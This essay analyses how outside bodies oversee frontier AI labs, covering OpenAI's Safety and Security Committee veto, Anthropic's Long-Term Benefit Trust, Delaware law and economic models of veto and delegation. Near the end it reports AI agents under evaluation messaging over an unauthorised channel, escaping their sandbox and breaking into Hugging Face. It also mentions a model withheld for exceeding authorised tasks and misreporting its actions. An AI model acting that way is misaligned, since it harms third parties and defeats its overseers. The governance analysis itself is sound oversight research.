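The example from the previous section can show how much this matters. Suppose each of the two members outside the for-profit board votes to halt a dangerous model with probability 0.8, and each of the other three with probability 0.5. The Committee then stops the model about 73% of the time. If the three instead vote to halt with probability 0.2, like the commercially minded directors in the earlier example, the figure falls to about 35%, well below the 63% for a board with four Trust-chosen directors. These numbers are only illustrations, and the duty to ignore profit should push the three towards a halt. Still, a veto held by people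 who think like the company's management may protect the public less than well-chosen directors would.

### How a veto can bind the board

Delaware law makes a corporation's board responsible for managing its business, unless the law itself or the company's charter provides otherwise. An outside body that disagrees with the directors can therefore stop a launch only if the company has given it that right in a form that a court will recognise.

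Such a right is most secure in the charter, because directors cannot amend the important parts on their own and anyone who deals with the company can read it. OpenAI put the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters in its charter, but agreed to create the Committee's approval right by contract.

Granting a veto by contract became legally uncertain in February 2024, when Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder. The agreement required the founder's approval before the bank's board could make a long list of decisions. The court held that these requirements took too much authority away from the board, although the bank could have put many of the same terms in its charter. A company that had given a safety body a similar contractual veto would have had reason to doubt that the veto was valid.

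Delaware's legislature changed the law a few months later. A corporation can now promise a stockholder, by contract, not to take specified actions without the approval of a named person or body. The OpenAI Foundation holds stock in the for-profit company, so a contract between them that requires the Committee's approval seems to fit the new rule. Anthropic's Trust is also a stockholder, and Anthropic could use either route to give the trustees a firmer veto than the approval right in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

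The parties to a contract can usually amend it whenever they both agree, which is a weakness here because the Foundation and the for-profit company have mostly the same directors. OpenAI must promptly send the California Attorney General the contract and any material amendment to it, and must give advance notice of any material change in the Committee's authority. These duties make it hard to weaken the veto quietly, but they do not by themselves require the attorney general's consent.

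A binding right also helps in ordinary disagreements that never reach a court. A chief executive could disregard the Committee's advice and launch on schedule if advice were all it could give. But if the company has signed an agreement not to launch without the Committee's consent, its lawyers will probably tell the chief executive to wait, and customers or investors could ask awkward questions if he launched anyway. As a last resort, the Foundation can remove directors who ignore a halt.

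### How the Committee has used its power

In 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the Committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the Committee's proceedings were confidential, but he said the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had, which he described as the ability to "request delays" until the company had dealt with certain risks. That sounds weaker than the power described in the agreements, which is to require a halt.

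Kolter gave a fuller answer on 12 May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the Committee had asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions, and that these requests had also delayed models. He also said nobody had pushed back when the Committee used its authority.

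This is the best public evidence that a body of this kind can change a launch. Kolter was under oath and knew the facts first-hand, but he had some interest in showing that his committee works, and he spoke in general terms. OpenAI has not said which models the Committee delayed, what the company changed in the meantime, or how long the delays lasted, and delays of a few days would be much weaker evidence than delays of several months.

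Delays caused by questions may matter more than the formal requests. If a model cannot launch before the Committee's final review, each unanswered question postpones the launch without any member having to accuse anybody of recklessness. Kolter's mention of a final review also suggests that in practice OpenAI brings important models to the Committee before launching them, which would make the Committee's power closer to a required approval than to an emergency brake.

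The Committee's role is less clear in the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote on 1 September 2026 that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and that it now believed these were sufficient for release. It launched the model two days later. The company's executives explained the decision to reporters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Neither OpenAI's statement of 1 September nor its safety overview at launch mentions the Committee.

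The Committee may well have reviewed and cleared Astra, since Kolter had described such reviews four months earlier. But the two announcements do not show whether it did, or whether it asked for any of the delay. Astra would be the most useful test of the veto so far, because the model exceeded the highest threshold in the company's policy and the company had strong commercial reasons to launch it.

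As far as the public record shows, OpenAI's management made the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told journalists that the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done.

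Opponents of a veto can fairly cite this decision, since a company that stops its own launches has less need of an outside body to do it. However, OpenAI made the decision when caution was easy to justify, about two months after disclosing that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it already had a good model on the market. Managers may find it harder to hold back a model when a rival has just overtaken them, and the case for a veto rests on such launches. OpenAI's managers may also have expected the Committee to object, in which case the veto contributed to the decision without being used.

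### A veto held in reserve

Critics can object that an unused veto will become a formality. The members have other jobs and no known staff of their own, and every approval makes the next one feel more routine. Stopping a launch means disappointing hundreds of people who have worked on it for months. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, but might also be only "words on paper". Calvin later signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found Kolter's testimony encouraging but asked for details of when and why the Committee had acted.

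Managers can also get around a veto by not submitting a model to the body that holds it. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. This is an opposing lawyer's allegation about a model released before the Committee existed. An expert witness, asked to assume that it was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. Courthouse News reported that former directors and an employee also described raising concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. Whether or not the GPT-4 Turbo allegation is true, the person who wants to launch a model should not be the one who decides whether it needs a review.

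A veto that rarely halts a launch may still be more than a formality, because managers prepare for a review they expect to be strict. Suppose they have a model with a doubtful safeguard, and three weeks of repairs would make it certain to pass. If they submit it unrepaired and the Committee halts it, the launch is delayed by eight weeks in all. If the probability of a halt is *q*, submitting it unrepaired delays the launch by 8*q* weeks on average. Managers who care only about delay will therefore make the repairs first whenever *q* is above 37.5%.

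If they expect the Committee to halt half of all doubtful models, they repair every one before submitting it. The Committee then halts nothing, and outsiders may conclude that it does no work. If they expect it to halt only one in ten, they submit all of them unrepaired. The Committee then halts one in ten on average, and the rest reach the public. The lenient committee has the longer record of halts, although the strict one protects the public far better.

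The number of halts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many models the Committee reviewed and what condition they were in. Two formal requests between September 2024 and May 2026 would suggest a much more demanding committee if it had reviewed five major models than if it had reviewed fifty. Requests for data caused further delays, which suggests that members were at least reading what the company sent them.

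The example also depends on managers believing that the Committee would notice the doubtful safeguard. If they think it will miss the problem, *q* is low no matter how strict its members are. The threat also weakens if managers see the Committee accept weak evidence several times in a row, so the Committee needs to use its veto occasionally to keep the threat credible.

A company can make the veto less likely to fall into disuse by requiring members to record a decision, with their reasons, on every major launch. Members who must sign an approval have more reason to study the test results than members who only have to refrain from objecting. They also cannot claim that they weren't consulted if the model later does harm.

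## The case for giving one body both powers

A veto protects the public only while the company's directors respect it. Directors who dislike it can amend the policy or contract that contains it, or launch the model despite the veto. Overseers who also elect the directors can dismiss them for doing either, which gives directors less reason to try. The overseers still need the veto because it could stop a launch that is days away, while replacing the board would take too long.

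Suppose a board abolishes a safety body's veto in January so that it can launch a model that month. If the body has no other power, it loses its say over this launch and every later one. If it also elects most of the directors, it might replace them by April, and the new board could restore the veto. That would be too late to stop the January launch, but the old directors would have lost their seats in exchange for only three months without the veto. Directors who foresaw this might leave the veto in place.

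Overseers can also use each power better if they have the other. People who review models find out which directors asked for more tests and which wanted to launch early, and can use this when they next fill a seat. The veto also gives them a milder remedy than dismissal. Without a veto, overseers who object to a launch must either accept it or start a fight over who runs the company, which can go badly, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023.

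### How the OpenAI Foundation combines them

The OpenAI Foundation already has both powers. Its Committee can halt a release, and its Class N stock in OpenAI's for-profit company lets it appoint and remove the company's directors.

However, the Committee can halt a release but cannot dismiss directors on its own. Its members are a small part of the Foundation's board, and the whole board presumably decides how to vote the Class N stock. To dismiss a director, they would have to persuade their colleagues, most of whom also sit on the for-profit board and might be voting on their own removal. The threat of dismissal is therefore weaker than the formal powers suggest.

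Judging by Kolter's testimony, the Foundation had not had to enforce a halt as of May 2026. The for-profit's directors may have complied because they knew the Foundation could remove them, or because the delays did them little harm.

### When the Trust must approve a Risk Report

Anthropic's Trust elects directors through its Class T stock, and the Responsible Scaling Policy gives it further duties, most of which concern Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's staff draft each report, collect criticism from colleagues, and send both to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy in light of it. They then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Trust, so the trustees ordinarily see a report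 only after the chief executive has approved it.

The policy makes an exception if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

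For example, suppose five companies sell models that could each help a terrorist make a weapon, and that having at least one such model on the market creates a 5% chance of catastrophe within a year. Each company can truthfully argue that its model's marginal risk is zero, because if it withdrew the model, the terrorist would use another company's and the chance would still be 5%. But if all five accept this argument, all five models stay on sale and the 5% risk remains, when it would disappear if they all withdrew.

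Anthropic sometimes accepts such an argument on the grounds that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic may be right. But commercial pressure gives a company a strong motive to believe this, and the argument depends on claims about rivals' models, which Anthropic cannot examine as thoroughly as its own. It therefore makes sense to require approval from people with no financial stake.

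Versions 3.0 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy both require the trustees' approval only when a marginal-risk argument plays a "major role", which is a higher bar than the partial reliance GovAI describes. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies only partly on such an argument, it does not need the trustees' approval, but it has to add material to the report, including a comparison with competitors and an account of its efforts to encourage regulation.

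The policy doesn't specify what counts as a major role or who decides whether marginal risk has played one. But it does put the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of judgment calls on interpretation, so one of the two people whose decision would go to the trustees may also decide whether it has to go to them. GovAI pointed out that the escape clause in Anthropic's earlier policy would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The approval rule instead tempts the company to call the absolute risk low so that it doesn't need the marginal argument.

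### Approving a report and approving a launch

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model. Suppose one comes out on 20 March and the company launches a much stronger model on 10 April. The company must publish an analysis of the new model's risks at launch, but the approval rule covers only Risk Reports. The next Risk Report may not appear until 20 September, so the model might be on sale for five months before the trustees first vote on a report that covers it.

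GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. Version 3.4 contains no such rule. If Anthropic adopted one and required the trustees' approval too, the trustees could veto the release of its most powerful models.

Unlike a launch veto, the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, if these pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report describes an unreleased "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic intends to keep for internal use. The trustees would have a vote on Model 2 if Anthropic's case for continuing to use it depended mainly on marginal risk.

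The policy doesn't specify what happens if the trustees refuse. Since it requires their approval, Anthropic presumably may not go ahead on the reasoning they rejected. But many of the models in a report are already on the market, and it's unclear whether the company would have to withdraw them, stop work on the next one, or just write a better report. The chief executive could also rewrite the report so that marginal risk no longer played a major role, and then approve it without the trustees.

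If the trustees thought this was a trick, they would have to ask the directors to stop the launch or restrict the model's use, and could begin replacing those who refused. A veto with unclear legal effect carries more weight when it comes from people who choose most of the board, which is a good practical argument for giving one body both powers.

The trustees are not known to have approved or refused a Risk Report under this rule. According to thezvi, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as low in the August report. If the company considered the absolute risk low enough, it didn't need a marginal-risk argument for that danger.

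The trustees may soon have occasion to use this right. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). One likely argument for ending the pause is that rivals have released equally capable models. If Anthropic relied heavily on that argument, it would need the trustees to approve the Risk Report containing it, though it might resume releases before the report was due.

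### Briefings and outside reviews

The trustees can judge a marginal-risk argument only if they understand the models, and they have no laboratory of their own. Version 3.2 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 29 April, partly addresses this by requiring the company to brief the Trust regularly on its plans for Risk Reports, including model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses. Trustees who hear about a model during training have time to ask questions before the company sets a launch date.

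The trustees can also request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must arrange one, either public or private. Without such a request, a full review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the overall assessment.

The same amendment gave the Trust the power to approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 had required Anthropic only to consult the board and the Trust about them. The policy already barred reviewing organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees can now also reject a reviewer that has no such interest but that they consider too friendly to the company.

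An earlier assessment by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, shows what the trustees could learn from an outside review. METR examined the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* allows for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, but still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the questions. Trustees with no technical staff might well have missed these problems, but they could easily have used METR's findings to ask for better evidence.

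As of the August report, the trustees had not requested a review. thezvi wrote that in their place he would request one next time. One reason to do so was the report's disclosure that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The trustees may have asked about this in private briefings, but outsiders cannot tell.

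The trustees' right to request a review is much stronger when they also have to approve the decision, because a review takes time. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days of receiving it, so the trustees could wait 37 days for an answer. If the report needs the trustees' approval, they can withhold approval until the review arrives. Otherwise, Anthropic can go ahead in the meantime.

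### Too much control in one place

Giving one body both powers could let a few people control a company in which they have invested nothing. They could choose directors who agreed with them and still block any model those directors wanted to launch. They could also use the veto to bargain over other matters. For instance, trustees who disliked a contract with an army could refuse to approve an unrelated model until the board cancelled the contract.

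A company can reduce this danger by limiting the veto to catastrophic risks and requiring written reasons for each refusal. The veto's holders also cannot use it to order a launch, spend the company's money or hire staff. These limits would make it hard for trustees to bargain openly, but they could still find a safety reason for a refusal they wanted for other purposes.

Another worry is that a company that captured the body would escape both checks at once. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of capturing any given body. If one body has both powers, it escapes both checks 20% of the time. If two bodies have one power each, and the captures are independent, it escapes both checks only 4% of the time, but it escapes at least one 36% of the time.

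The benefit of separating the powers depends on whether either one can make up for the loss of the other. A sound veto body can stop launches under a bad board, but only until the board finds a way to weaken the veto. Sound trustees can elect directors who would reject a dangerous launch even if a captured veto body approved it, but those directors may be outvoted. The risk of failure with two bodies is therefore probably between 4% and 36%, which may be higher or lower than the risk with one body holding both powers.

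Trustees might also hesitate to veto a launch approved by directors they had chosen, because the veto would suggest that they had chosen badly. This seems a real drawback of combining the powers, since a separate body wouldn't have this problem. But directors can make a reasonable decision on the evidence they have and still be wrong. Trustees could ask for a delay without accusing anyone of poor judgment, as OpenAI's Committee apparently did when it asked for more data.

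### Rights in a policy and rights in a charter

Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees can advise but not vote. Four directors could therefore remove the Trust's approval right soon after consulting it. thezvi wrote that Anthropic could change the contents of version 3.0 at any time, and called that version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

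The Trust's rights differ considerably in how firmly they bind the company.

| What the Trust may do | Where the right comes from | Who can change it without the trustees' consent |
|---|---|---|
| Elect and remove directors | Charter | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |
| Receive notice of certain major board actions | Charter | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |
| Request information from the company | Agreement with the company | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |
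| Approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role | Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Receive regular briefings, request external reviews and approve reviewers | Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The company's record justifies some of this concern. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Many people had thought that commitment was binding. The company then amended the new policy four times in less than five months.

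But none of the four amendments reduced the Trust's role, and version 3.2 enlarged it. Frequent revision also helps in a field that changes this fast. Anthropic's older policies defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a specific list of required controls, and the company has since stopped using the levels to set requirements for future models. If the charter had defined the Trust's right of approval in terms of those levels, the right might now be secure, but nobody would know how to apply it.

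Anthropic must also publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and list what changed. Directors who removed the approval right would have to do so publicly, shortly after hearing the trustees' views on the removal.

The trustees' appointment power gives the policy some further protection. The Trust does not elect three of the seven directors, and those three cannot pass an amendment alone, so at least one director chosen by the Trust would have to vote for it. That director would be free to do so, and might sincerely believe that the approval right did more harm than good.

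Anthropic could also divide the rules between the policy and the charter. It could leave the details of Risk Reports in the policy, where staff can update them, and add one sentence to the charter forbidding the board to reduce the Trust's role in the reports without the trustees' consent. Under Delaware law, the board would have to propose this amendment and the stockholders would have to approve it. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they could probably approve it by themselves.

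## Which power acts in time, and with what knowledge

Anthropic launched models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September, 22 September and 28 September 2026. The gaps were 45, 39, 21 and 6 days. An overseer who started work on each model when the previous one came out would have had about four weeks on average to judge it and act, but only six days for the last one. The pause on new advanced models that Dario Amodei announced in November has interrupted these launches, but several models may be ready by the time it ends.

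### How long the Trust takes to fill a seat

The Trust announced its first four directors between May 2024 and April 2026, nearly eight months apart on average. The longest gap, about a year, was between Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, whose appointment NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic appoints Netflix Chairman Reed Hastings to AI startup's board of directors* reported on 28 May 2025. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust had planned to elect a director in September 2023, eight months before it announced Kreps, its first choice.

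Kreps has since left. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous loops (2026) wrote that he resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest, and that the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. If so, the majority that Anthropic announced on 14 April lasted less than seven weeks, and all five launches came while directors chosen by the Trust held only three of the six filled seats. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

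In the earlier voting example, leaving one of the Trust's four seats empty lowers the chance that the board halts a dangerous model from 63% to about 35%. The three remaining Trust-chosen directors each vote to halt with probability 0.8, the other three, including the chief executive, each do so with probability 0.2, and the chief executive's vote decides a tie. Filling the seat with a director whom the Trust did not choose gave 37%, so an empty seat is slightly worse. The actual vacancy may have made no difference to the five launches, since Anthropic has not disclosed whether its board voted on any of them.

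The Trust has also had vacancies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, but two of the first five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by the spring of 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that neither had been replaced by 31 May. Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had joined. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had been appointed and that two more of the original trustees had left. That left two of the five seats empty.

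It took about six months to fill one of the vacant seats. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Anthropic listed him as one of four trustees. Cuéllar then stepped down to join the company, which left three again. On 21 October, nine months after the January announcement, CNA reported that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined. He filled one of two vacant seats, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Judging by these announcements, the Trust has not had five trustees since early 2024.

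Three trustees can still elect and remove directors, and they may agree faster than five would. But each has more to read, and if one is travelling or has a conflict of interest, the other two must agree on everything. They also have to look for new trustees, which leaves less time for finding directors.

### Removing a director in an emergency

The trustees made these appointments without any known urgency, so the long gaps do not show how fast they could act if a launch alarmed them. Delaware law ordinarily lets stockholders remove a director in writing, without giving a reason or calling a meeting, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Where these rules apply, the trustees could remove a director in an afternoon, because the Trust holds the only share of Class T stock and nobody else needs to sign.

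Anthropic's agreements may add steps. According to loops, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the Trust is apparently a party, was public as of 7 October 2026. In loops's view, the voting agreement might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Directors may also become harder to remove once the board moves to staggered terms, because Delaware's default rule for such boards allows removal only for cause, such as serious misconduct. A charter can override that rule.

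The charter sets one specific deadline. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that, as of 2024, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total voting power. The drafters presumably thought five days was enough for the trustees to act usefully, which they would do mainly by replacing directors. loops adds that the charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice if Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model. This probably refers to handing over the model itself, since selling access leaves the model with Anthropic. If so, an ordinary launch would not trigger the notice.

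Removing directors is not enough to stop a launch, however. Suppose the board is back to seven members, and two of the four Trust-chosen directors want to halt a launch while the other five members want to proceed. If the trustees side with the two and remove the other two Trust-chosen directors, the vote is still two against three. If only one Trust-chosen director wants to proceed, removing that person produces a three-to-three tie, which the chief executive could break under the rule that loops described. The trustees therefore have to find replacements to stop the launch as long as the three directors they did not choose vote together.

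Finding replacement directors is probably the slowest step. A candidate has to be willing to join a divided board at a few days' notice, have no serious conflict of interest, and learn enough about the model to vote on it responsibly. The trustees apparently need the nominating committee's consent to fill one of the seats, and if the dissenter holds that seat, Anthropic's president also has a say in choosing the replacement. The trustees could save weeks by keeping a short list of people who have agreed to serve temporarily. They are not known to have one, and the long vacancy after Kreps left suggests they had no such list or saw no need to use it.

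The trustees may also hesitate to dismiss a director because the dismissal would soon become public. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, US securities rules require it to disclose a director's departure within four business days. Investors would learn that the trustees had dismissed someone over a model, and the share price could fall before the replacement had attended a board meeting.

The trustees could probably use their position fastest by telephoning a director. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Hastings is Anthropic's lead independent director, a role that usually includes calling the outside directors together. If the trustees persuaded him on a Monday, the board could discuss the launch by Wednesday, but halting it would still depend on his colleagues' votes.

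### How fast a veto can work

A committee with a release veto doesn't have to recruit anyone. It can act as soon as enough members agree, so it needs only the time it takes them to understand the model. If they can only halt a release, they must also finish before the launch date, and the managers who set that date can leave them very little time.

Meta's Oversight Board gives some idea of how long case-by-case review takes. It decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, normally within 90 days. Expedited review, for urgent cases, can take from 48 hours to 30 days. In December 2023, the board published its first expedited decisions, about videos from the Israel–Hamas war, 12 days after announcing that it would hear the cases.

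If the company launched a model every 28 days and a committee took 90 days to review each one, the committee would have about three models under review at any time. That is too many for five people with other jobs. They would need to work at close to the expedited pace or fully examine only the most capable models. Even the expedited pace may be unrealistic, because a model's safety tests can fill hundreds of pages, while a video takes only a few minutes to watch. Delay is also a more serious problem with models than with posts, because a deleted post can be restored later but the harm a model has already done cannot be undone.

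OpenAI has not disclosed how long its own Committee takes over a review.

Progress in AI may soon make all of these timetables too slow. Christiano thinks AI systems could become able to fully automate AI research within several months to several years. *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), an Italian news article, quotes his warning that the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At its past pace, the Trust would appoint about one new director in those six months. By the time a committee finished a 90-day review of a model, the company could already have replaced that model internally with a much stronger one.

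### Formal and real authority

Even a fast veto is of little use if its holder doesn't know which model to stop. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They call the right to make a decision formal authority, and actual control over it real authority. If a chief executive signs whatever budget the finance department prepares, the chief executive has formal authority over the budget and the department has real authority. Signing may be sensible, since a chief executive who doesn't understand the figures would probably make the budget worse by changing it.

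In their model, an overseer and a subordinate face several possible projects. Some would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose at random. The overseer finds out what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed overseer picks the best project and gets the full benefit, which we can count as 1. An uninformed overseer accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, and the subordinate's favourite is also the overseer's with probability *a*. If neither of them is informed, they do nothing and the benefit is 0. The overseer's expected benefit, as a share of the best outcome, is therefore

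*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*.

The first term covers cases where the overseer is informed. The second covers cases where only the subordinate is informed, weighted by the chance that their interests match.

Suppose the people running the company are informed with probability *e* = 0.9, and the body overseeing them is itself informed with probability *E*. A body with a release veto oversees managers who share its interests with probability *a* = 0.6, so it gets 0.54 + 0.46*E*. A body that chooses directors knows nothing about the particular launch (*E* = 0), but the people it has chosen share its interests with probability *a* = 0.9, so it gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The body with the veto does better only if its *E* exceeds about 0.59, which means it has to understand the model for itself in roughly three cases out of five.

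| Chance that the overseer is informed (*E*) | Veto over managers | Choosing directors only | Choosing directors and a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

In the last column, one body chooses the directors and can also overrule them when it is informed. The body never does worse than with appointment power alone, because it can accept the directors' judgment when it is uninformed. This supports combining the two powers, though the formula leaves out the resources the body needs to become informed.

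The threshold of 0.59 depends on two generous assumptions about directors. The first is that part-time directors are as well informed as the managers who built the model. If the directors are informed with probability 0.7 instead, choosing them is worth only 0.63, and a veto is better once *E* passes about 0.20. The second assumption is that the Trust-chosen directors decide alone, although they have to win a vote against up to three colleagues.

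Keeping *e* fixed is another simplification that favours the veto. Much of Aghion and Tirole's paper is about how *e* changes. A subordinate who expects the overseer to interfere has less reason to study the options, because the overseer may ignore the result. If the veto reduced managers' *e* to 0.8 in this way, the threshold would rise to about 0.63. With safety, a veto could also raise *e*, because managers who need approval to launch have to collect evidence they might otherwise have skipped.

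The formula gives every failure equal weight. An overseer who thinks releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a harmless one should accept a veto at a lower *E* than these figures suggest.

### When a veto leads to worse proposals

Later economists asked when an overseer should let a better-informed subordinate decide. Suppose a model needs between 0 and 12 more weeks of testing, with every length equally likely, and only the managers know the right number. They want to launch early, so they always cut two weeks from it. If the overseer lets them decide, testing is at most two weeks too short. If the overseer decides instead, the best guess is six weeks, which is wrong by three weeks on average. Letting the managers decide is better unless they cut more than about three and a half weeks.

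The overseer could ask them for advice first, but they have a reason to understate the time needed, and an overseer who knows this will trust what they report only as a rough guide. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein found that delegating the decision is better than asking for advice and then deciding, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the overseer's uncertainty.

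Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the overseer worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Subordinates who fear a refusal propose what they expect to pass, so the proposal reflects less of what they know. In some cases the overseer does best by delegating to an intermediary. The Trust does something similar when it gives decisions to directors whose interests are closer to its own than the managers' are.

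*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Anthony Marino, 2007) showed that the result about vetoes depends on how the veto is modelled, and that a veto can be better than delegation even when the two sides' interests are close enough for useful communication. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Tymofiy Mylovanov, 2008) showed that a veto can give the overseer the best result any decision rule could achieve, if the overseer chooses well what happens after a refusal.

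If overseers refuse an AI launch, the default could be a limited release. The company could offer the model only to selected customers, or with its most dangerous capabilities switched off, until the overseers were satisfied. Managers would then lose less if an honest proposal failed. If Anthropic's trustees rejected a Risk Report, they and the company would have to guess what the default was.

These economists weren't writing about catastrophes, and in their models the subordinate knows everything that matters, which nobody does about a new AI model. But Dessein's exception for extreme conflicts is still relevant. Managers and the public want nearly the same thing from a routine update, but they may want very different things from a model that could earn tens of billions of dollars and might also help someone carry out a large attack. This is a second reason, besides the delay a veto causes,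 to reserve the veto for such launches.

### What the trustees and the Committee know

Nobody can measure *E* for the trustees or the Committee's members, but their backgrounds and the help they get give some idea of it. AI safety is one of the fields Anthropic wants on the Trust, but the four trustees in office after Stubbs joined came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Matheny and Christiano, whom *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* calls the Trust's two AI safety experts, had left more than two years earlier.

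Stubbs may partly fill the gap. UA.News reports that he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and that he has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that uses AI, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. That is good preparation for interpreting safety tests, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the tenth attempt. Anthropic's regular briefings will also help, but the company decides how to present the results.

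The Committee's members have more technical knowledge. Christiano wrote that he hoped to provide expertise at a critical moment, and either he or Kolter could probably find a weak argument in a safety evaluation without help. But they have less time than a full-time reviewer, and may not have anyone to do the reading for them.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and noted that the Committee has only part-time board members. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the for-profit company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization."

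OpenAI may be lending staff to the Committee without announcing it. Its agreements with the attorneys general require it to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. Borrowed staff would save the members time, but they would be reviewing their colleagues' work and might expect to return to the same managers. A handful of permanent employees who worked only for the Committee would cost almost nothing by OpenAI's standards.

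The Committee also depends on how well the company investigates its own models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report is right, the change may have reduced *e*, which would leave the Committee with less information however carefully its members read.

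### An incident before any launch

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A veto limited to releases would not have prevented this, because it happened during an evaluation, before anyone had asked to release anything.

The overseers would have had time to act if they had known. According to Not For Private Gain's account, compiled from OpenAI's disclosures, the agents were already exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel on 12 May, about two months before the attack. Staff noticed this but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, people responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed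 the evaluations three days later, and the break-in followed. The company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

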